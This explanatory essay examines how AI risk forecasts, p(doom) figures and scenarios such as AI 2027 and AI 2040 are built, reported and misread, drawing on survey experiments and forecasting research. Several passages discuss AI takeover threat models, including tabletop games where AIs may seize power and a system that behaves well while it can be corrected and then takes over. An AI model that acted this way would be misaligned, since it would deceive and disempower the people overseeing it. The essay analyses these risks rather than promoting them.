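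The title probably explains why so many people thought the authors were sure of 2027, but not why journalists attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo or where Inc. got the idea of an apocalypse in April. A title without a year might have drawn far less attention, and the authors judged that renaming the scenario later would have significant drawbacks and only repeat what they had already been saying.

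Marcus makes a similar mistake in the other direction by treating a later median as proof that the early date was impossible. He concludes that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". But a median of around 2030 is compatible with a sizeable chance of AGI before that term ends, and the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update brought its dates forward again.

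### Whether a nearer date worries people more

People who publicise short timelines often assume that a nearer date will frighten people into demanding action. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this assumption with a survey experiment about job losses, not catastrophe.

An experiment in March 2024 randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of jobs, including software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year this "transformative AI" would arrive. The control group received no timeline.

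The participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, the idea that people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. The 2026 text should have had the strongest effect under that theory.

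Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found them modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised concern about job loss.

The experiment can rule out a large surge of alarm over the 2026 date, but not a slight one. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes/no question that splits opinion evenly, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups of that size would usually not be statistically significant. Pooling the three forecast groups lowers the threshold to about five points, which may be why a small effect appeared only in the pooled comparison.

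Reports distorted the study in some of the same ways they distorted *AI 2027*. UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and later that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The paper's abstract supports only the second claim. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* then reported that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

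The published results don't show that the two texts differed in their effect on worry. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 text by 5, each with a margin of error of 5.5. Only the 2060 effect would be significant, but the one-point difference could easily be chance.

### Did 2026 seem too soon to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worked because it was more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since in early 2024 most people could see little sign that a machine would be doing everything at their workplace in two years. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and the other evidence is mixed.

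Some survey evidence suggests that the public does not assume very advanced AI will arrive. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments, including AGI and uncontrollable superintelligence. The strong consensus was on medical breakthroughs, which 82.6% expected.

Older American surveys point the other way. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report on US public opinion, found that Americans expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than AI researchers did. A 2017 pilot survey with a different definition and sample gave similar results. If Americans did not find early dates absurd then, it is less clear why 2026 would have seemed incredible in 2024. However, people can expect such machines soon without expecting to lose their own jobs to them.

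The 2060 result is also odd. According to ScienceBlog, the question was about job loss within the next decade, and someone who fully believed that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 should have felt safer about those ten years, not more worried. If the effect is real, the text may have worked mainly by making people think about automation, and the year may have mattered little.

Or the result may be a fluke. A study that makes fifteen independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a better than even chance of producing at least one.

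Credibility explains the lack of any effect on policy preferences even less well. If people supported retraining or a basic income whenever they found a warning believable, the 2060 text should have increased that support along with the worry. Zhang had also reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) that the threat of automation did not change policy preferences. A better test of credibility would keep the date the same and randomly vary its source, such as a forecaster with a good record or a company selling AI.

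The results may not apply to forecasts of catastrophe. People have long experience of technology replacing jobs, and many already hold firm political views about welfare and retraining, but few have settled opinions on how governments should prevent human extinction. That could make them easier to persuade, or quicker to dismiss the whole subject.

### Missed dates and early warnings

A forecaster who publishes an early date also risks being seen to miss it. Krishnan's reaction suggests that an official who feels misled about 2027 may take a warning about 2030 less seriously. In this case, the press reported that a prediction for 2027 had failed when 2026 had barely begun, so the forecasters were penalized for revising their forecast rather than for missing the date. If that is usual, forecasters have a reason to keep quiet when they change their minds.

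Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify this by the middle of that year, but could not determine what probability Anthropic had in mind, since some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50% and others did not. The probability matters because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, and people who score forecasts as hits or misses will then call the forecaster wrong even if 20% was exactly right.

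The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. It estimated in its April 2026 update that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and Lifland and colleagues later raised the figure to 70–90%. The group is assessing its own work, but a percentage like this is more informative than a judgment about a single year.

Those who defend early warnings reply that governments can't wait for a reliable date before they prepare. If a government needs five years to build up testing bodies and pass laws, and forecasters give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in that time, the government has a 25% chance of finishing too late even if it starts today. That risk rises with each year it waits for a firmer forecast.

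In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) makes the case for preparing for advanced AI without relying on any particular year. Toner argues that forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly fall between three and twenty years away, and that even twenty years is not long to develop ways of measuring and controlling such systems, set up independent checks and reach international agreement. This argument would still hold if AGI did not arrive in 2027 or 2030. It suggests that people who want governments to prepare have little need to stake their credibility on the earliest plausible date, especially if near dates do as little for public support as Menon and Zhang found.

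Weather forecasters have dealt with false alarms for much longer, and research on weather warnings gives some support to both sides. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people evacuated.

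A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn is closer to the problem of presenting a date. Participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions.

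The comparison with AI is loose, because nobody has had the kind of practice with AGI forecasts that the participants had with frost forecasts. They saw many forecasts and learned the next day whether each had come true, so they could work out what a 30% chance of frost meant.

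## Whether a single probability of catastrophe informs or misleads

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler, commenting on the forum LessWrong, wondered why people had overestimated it so consistently and suggested that predictions of doom attract attention. Within a year, another user's post, *Disambiguating Doom*, listed five meanings of "doom", including the deaths of billions of people, human extinction, and the loss of most of the future's moral value. These outcomes can happen separately. A nuclear war could kill billions but leave enough survivors to recover, and a permanent dystopia could eliminate most of the future's moral value without causing extinction.

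People adopted the shorthand anyway, usually without defining it. In March 2023 Scott Alexander collected estimates from people worried about AI (SSC Podcast, 2023). They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. Alexander noted that one of the estimates was an answer to only a "somewhat related question".

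In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a closed forum on AI by asking every participant for their p(doom). According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer later declined to give his own.

The term reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside compared it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

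### One set of beliefs, many figures

Suppose two people agree on all of the following:

- AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2100.
- There is a 60% chance that governments and companies make a serious effort to keep it under control.
- If they make the effort, AGI has a 10% chance of permanently taking control from humanity. If they don't, the chance is 50%.
- Half of all such takeovers end in human extinction, and everything happens soon after AGI arrives.

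Either of them could truthfully give any of these figures as their p(doom).

| What the person means by p(doom) | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if AGI arrives and nobody makes a serious effort | assumed | 50% |
| Takeover, if AGI arrives | 60% × 10% + 40% × 50% | 26% |
| Takeover by 2100 | 90% × 26% | 23% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 90% × 26% × 50% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2036 | 50% × 26% × 50% | 6.5% |
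| Extinction by 2036, if there is a serious effort | 50% × 10% × 50% | 2.5% |

If one says 50% and the other 2.5%, an audience will assume that they disagree profoundly.

Something similar happened to Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, who published several estimates in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period. On 3 May, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) attached its figure to a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The Independent's headline the same day gave a 50% chance of "doom". Each figure was roughly right for one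 of the outcomes, but readers couldn't have known that from the two headlines.

The end date of a forecast is also easy to misreport. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", meaning ten years. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", although the article itself had it right. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030. If the risk is the same each year, 10% over ten years is only about 4% over four, so the earlier deadline makes Hubinger sound more than twice as alarmed. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* kept the ten years but attributed the estimate to Coxon and changed "more than 10%" to 10%.

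A person can even have two figures for the same event. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That was his independent impression, and he reached his more familiar figure of 10–20% by allowing for other people's opinions.

Forecasters also differ in how much of society's response they include in their estimates. Christiano's 22% estimate for AI takeover accounts for realistic efforts to prevent one. It combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that their AI-built successors do so later. Christiano thought the 15% would be more like 50% if no one made any effort to prevent a takeover, but doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation.

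*If Anyone Builds It* objects to any single figure because people can have a high p(doom) either because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe or because they think humanity could prevent it but won't. If most people hold the second view but everyone assumes they hold the first, their pessimism could discourage efforts that would have worked. Christiano avoided this problem when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He gave no number, but said he expected a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, which identifies what a government would need to change.

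### Splitting the figure into steps

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate.

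Knowing the steps lets a reader adjust them. Someone who gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving within a decade, and agrees with Bengio about everything else, gets 36% instead of 20%. The steps also show which probability a piece of evidence affects. A new benchmark result, for example, is relevant to the first probability but has very little bearing on the second.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe through a long chain of steps tends to produce a low answer. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance, the product is 12%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. Most people hesitate to say 90% about anything to do with the future of AI, and repeating that caution at each step makes the final estimate much more optimistic.

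Forecasters can also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has occurred. The chance of both is 45%, but multiplying the two overall figures gives 25%. A chain also describes only one route to disaster, and the total probability has to include the others. Christiano reaches 46% by adding up separate routes: 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes.

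The bias reverses if the forecaster breaks survival into steps instead of catastrophe. If survival requires six things to go right, each with a 70% chance, the estimate is 12% for survival and 88% for catastrophe. Readers can check this kind of estimate by asking whether the opposite outcome would look just as unlikely when broken into as many steps.

Cautious reporting has a similar effect. In a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one participant complained that when researchers state only the bottom of the range they consider reasonable, readers anchor on it. L'Express's treatment of Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a small example.

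### The case for keeping these figures out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI, though they don't mind such forecasting as an academic exercise. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. A forecaster could justify it with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for AI.

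An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, the *reference class*. The choice of class may change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

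Defenders of forecasting point out that governments already have to judge other risks with hardly any precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials must decide whether a particular move makes another nuclear war more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that AI differs only in degree, but the difference is very large. Nuclear planners know what the weapons do and have several close calls to study. The precedents for AI are so weak that two reasonable people can choose different ones and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

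Astronomers have a model for estimating the risk from huge asteroids, even though nobody has ever seen one strike. Records of thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, and data from nuclear tests help astronomers work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this doesn't show whether people would lose control of it. One reader of the essay added that astronomers can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, whereas AI has no such baseline of inaction, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a good product.

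The best reply is that the critics also judge probabilities without a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. That is a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and they have no reference class or validated model for it either. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high.

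Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. The principle also leaves out the risk that a company building dangerous AI would impose on people who never agreed to it.

Without a record of past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a judgement and ask others to trust it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

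A good record elsewhere may not help anyone choose between them. If someone who had correctly predicted every recent election announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes a forecaster who exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. F is better, but if the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion.

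Those totals depend heavily on which questions are asked. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because G expects ten events to happen and only about five do. So it is possible to identify someone who habitually exaggerates the chance of rare events, as long as there are enough rare events to ask about.

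*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project whose contributors include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters, if they occur, will show whether the forecasts are any good. The forecast probability of the largest is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. This resembles the astronomers' method, except that an AI takeover may not be a bigger version of an AI accident. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it might cause no small disasters before taking over.

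Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are too high. They suspect that people inclined to expect a catastrophe are over-represented among both forecasters and AI experts. Scoring rules may also push the figures up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. But a high estimate may still be correct. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the average is about 1%, which is the right number for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

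Accountability is the strongest argument for giving figures. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, reported a p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. If he had said "very worried" both times, nobody could have noticed the change or asked what caused it. Numbers also help locate a disagreement. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the power grid for a day, one person's estimate might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another's from 10% to 10.2%. The difference would show that the second person had already expected something of the kind and the first had not.

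A 10% estimate is still not a measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a cost-benefit analysis that multiplies it by billions of lives will favor drastic measures on very little evidence. They are less convincing when they call for an end to the "charade of quantification", since a policymaker who ignores the figures still has to decide whether the risk is worth acting on. They also make a more modest request, that forecasters publish their reasoning with the number. Doing so would clear up most of the confusion over Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates.

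Even a correct number may leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

### A badge of membership

In *The doom scale*, Levin describes "So what's your p-doom?" as a casual opening line at San Francisco house parties. *If Anyone Builds It* complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards", as though they came from a science fiction story. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), an early guide for outsiders, explained that a high figure "means you're a doomer".

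Some of the people who most want the public to take AI risk seriously worry about the use of a single probability of catastrophe, or p(doom). They argue that a high p(doom) now signals which side someone is on, which gives people social reasons to raise or lower their number. The term also makes everyone who uses it look like a single group, which opponents can dismiss as soon as one member argues badly. Most people also find explicit probabilities strange, so a listener who hears a strange claim in that form may reject both the claim and the number. On this view, campaigners should tell a general audience that companies are gambling with people's lives, and give percentages only to people who are used to them.

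The opposing argument comes from the same community. Effective altruists used to defend work on existential risk by pointing to the number of people who might live in the future, perhaps 10<sup>35</sup>. By that reasoning, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction seems to outweigh everything else. Many people regarded this as mathematical blackmail, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager. A 10% chance of extinction makes the argument unnecessary. With eight billion people alive today, it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act even for someone who gives no thought to future generations.

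Dropping the argument from vast stakes improved the case for taking AI risk seriously, but the case now depends entirely on the probability estimate. Sceptics have noticed that estimates of p(doom) rose after that argument fell out of favour. The estimates alone don't show whether the people making them were responding to rapid progress in AI or needed a larger number to support their case.

Some people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing by Anthropic in the weeks before it sold shares to the public. Others considered the post a communications disaster. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that Hubinger had also called the risk from existing models "low", but this qualification spread much less widely than the 10% figure.

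### What readers make of words and ranges

Anyone who avoids numbers has to use words, and people interpret those very differently. In 1964 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed fixed numerical ranges for phrases such as "probable". Richards Heuer later reported that 23 NATO officers often assigned very different probabilities to the same phrase.

David Budescu and colleagues found the same problem in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which use an official scale of probability words. According to the summary of their work in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' interpretations rarely matched the official scale, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. Some readers put the terms in the wrong order. Readers also tended to interpret high probabilities as lower than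 the scientists meant and low ones as higher.

*Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites earlier research which found that people take a phrase such as "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes something severe. The word may therefore sound more probable in a sentence about extinction than in one about rain.

Combining words and numbers seems to work best. The same earlier studies found that readers understood a phrase better when the range appeared next to it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of format with the official vocabulary of US intelligence, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. By that standard, an analyst who put the chance of human extinction at 10% would correctly describe it as "very unlikely", but hardly anyone would connect that description with Hubinger's post.

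Experts sometimes hesitate to admit uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, which used news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Numerical ranges reduced trust only a little. Readers' existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, in which a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

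Older research on environmental health risks was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

The findings on words probably apply to AI catastrophe with little change, because researchers can test how people read a phrase without waiting for the event. The findings on trust are harder to transfer. Statisticians have a method for estimating the true number of immigrants, and the range describes how far off their estimate might be. But a range for p(doom) describes how unsure someone is of their own opinion, and no later count will show whether the range was right.

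The ranges can also be much wider than those a statistics office would publish. Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" in 2023. Some readers will admire the honesty of that answer, and others will conclude that Leike doesn't know. Both would be right, but they might want their governments to respond very differently.

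## How scenarios are built and why detail persuades

Someone who hears "10%" learns how worried the speaker is, but not what the speaker expects to happen. A scenario describes what might happen, but usually gives no probability. Readers then have to guess how likely the authors think the story is, and the right guess depends on how the authors chose the story. Some authors write down the path they find most likely. Others combine a few uncertainties to cover a range of futures, or describe a path they want governments to take. All three kinds look much alike, with dates, invented companies and worried presidents.

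### Forecast scenarios

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that at each point they chose the continuation that seemed most likely. They based the figures on trend extrapolations and separate research supplements, and more than 100 people gave them feedback.

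*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which people play governments, AI companies and the AIs. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo describes how these games usually go. They open a few months before AI takes over AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. The United States and China race each other, and by the end superintelligent AIs could easily seize power if they wanted to. The person playing the AIs decides whether they want to. The games may show how people would react to each other under pressure, but they are not evidence of whether real AIs would try to seize power.

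*AI 2027* has two endings. The authors reached the "race" ending first, without aiming for any particular result, then wrote the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Readers can infer that in April 2025 the authors found each turn on the way to the race ending at least as likely as any alternative they had considered, but not that they thought the whole story likely or the two endings equally likely.

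An author who chooses the most likely next step every time can miss the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone and a 40% chance that they take control. If they leave the companies alone, four different things could happen next, each with a 25% chance. If they take control, one result is 90% likely. The author would have governments leave the companies alone, and the finished story would have a 15% chance (60% × 25%). The story in which governments take control and the 90% result follows has a 36% chance (40% × 90%).

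### Exploratory sets

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025 to help policymakers test their plans against several futures. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau" AI hits technical limits, and in "Big AI" a few companies come to dominate. The other three are called "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". Each scenario has two endings.

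The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine, which it turned into yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, and another was whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with feedback from 20 experts. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff more plausible, so the team wrote both endings.

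The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. Readers cannot work out probabilities from the set either, because the share of bad endings among the ten scenarios mostly reflects what the team thought policymakers should worry about. For example, the centre left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says that such futures are not unlikely, but that misuse is more relevant to policy.

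The centre makes one claim about likelihood, listing "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among the main lessons in its summary. The lack of an uneventful future among its scenarios is not evidence for this, because the authors chose them partly to provoke thought. The claim may well be true anyway, since the centre argues that even today's AI will change work and culture as it spreads.

Readers may infer that the authors consider each scenario coherent, possible and worth preparing for. The same applies to similar sets, such as *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which the British government's science office (GO-Science) built five scenarios from six uncertainties.

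Agreement between such a set and *AI 2027* is weaker evidence than it seems, because the centre used the *AI 2027* projections of computing power as a benchmark for its own, and its 20 experts included both Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Normative scenarios

In July 2026 the same forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what they think should happen. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they find it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and to let each other check that they are doing so. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

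In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains that the authors assume the United States makes good choices, while every other country follows its own interests, even when that means obstructing the Americans. Most of the events in the story are therefore predictions of what would happen if governments adopted the authors' main recommendations.

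Readers had trouble telling the recommendations from the predictions, and Kokotajlo admitted to 80,000 Hours that the authors could have been clearer. For example, the American government in the story shares the wealth from AI with its citizens and gives foreigners much less. The authors recommend sharing the money with foreigners too, but the unequal split is their guess about what politicians would accept. Other details serve the story. People hand power to AIs in 2040, and the final jump to superintelligence comes soon afterward "just for narrative flow", according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure the jump was safe.

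The authors also published their odds, in a supplement that compares Plan A with the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports those odds as of October. The second column below gives the range across five authors, and the other two give Lifland's estimates for what happens if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover, if attempted | Chance of a great future, if attempted |
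|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. Taken at face value, they imply about a 1% to 6% chance that the world gets a great future through Plan A. The authors spent a year on a story they think will probably not happen, which makes sense because the story is a recommendation. Readers can infer only that the authors think the path could be followed and prefer it to the others they examined.

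### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely, because all of the steps have to happen. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that when Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, read *AI 2040*, he first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still the best available. Zvi adds that surprising things happen all the time, so a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely than one with some.

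That is a fair defence of including surprises, but it doesn't make any particular surprise more likely. A better answer to the calculation is that few readers need the whole story to come true. If the ten steps were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least eight happened. The same outcome can also happen in other ways, so an AI takeover may be much more likely than one particular story about it.

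The calculation matters most for plans, because one failed step may make the whole plan fail. A treaty that needs ten things to go right may be worthless if only eight do, whereas a forecast that gets eight of ten steps right is a good one.

### Why detail makes a story seem more likely

In one ending of the "Plateau" scenario, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large AI models in 2028, after a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model and hackers use the altered versions in a wave of automated attacks. A ban that follows such attacks can't be more likely than a ban for any reason, but most people would probably find the ban more believable with this background than without it.

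The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of error the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. In their best-known test, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

At a forecasting conference in July 1982, they ran a test closer to AI scenarios. Some of the professional forecasters there estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them was individually inconsistent. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of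 Poland. The invasion gave the others a reason for the suspension, and they treated this added condition as evidence.

Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but how often people make the error depends on the wording. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 65% of participants made it when asked for percentages of the men in a health survey, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people read "probable" as "plausible", which would mean that choosing the feminist bank teller is no mistake. Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2001 that asking for frequencies removed the error in some versions of the problem but not in others. A 2021 replication by Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that asking for frequencies did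 not eliminate it. Scenario writers could still use the method by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include each step.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would reach a major bowl game than people who imagined it having a bad one.

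Later studies found that imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. Ariel Levi and John Pryor asked people about a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, and found that imagining one candidate winning had little effect on their predictions unless they also imagined reasons for the win. Steven Sherman and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. Familiar symptoms such as headaches made the students think they were more likely to catch it, but vague ones such as an inflamed liver made them think it less likely. If the same holds for AI, a scenario that explains how a takeover happens should persuade more than one that only describes it, and a takeover that readers struggle to picture could leave them less worried than before.

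Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how being absorbed in a story, which they called *transportation*, affects readers. In four experiments, published in 2000, nearly 700 people read short narratives, including one about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs more consistent with the story, for instance about how dangerous such patients are, and noticed fewer things in it that seemed false. The first three experiments only measured absorption, so the link might have arisen because people who already agreed with the story found it more absorbing. In the fourth, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made the story less absorbing, and these readers' beliefs changed less.

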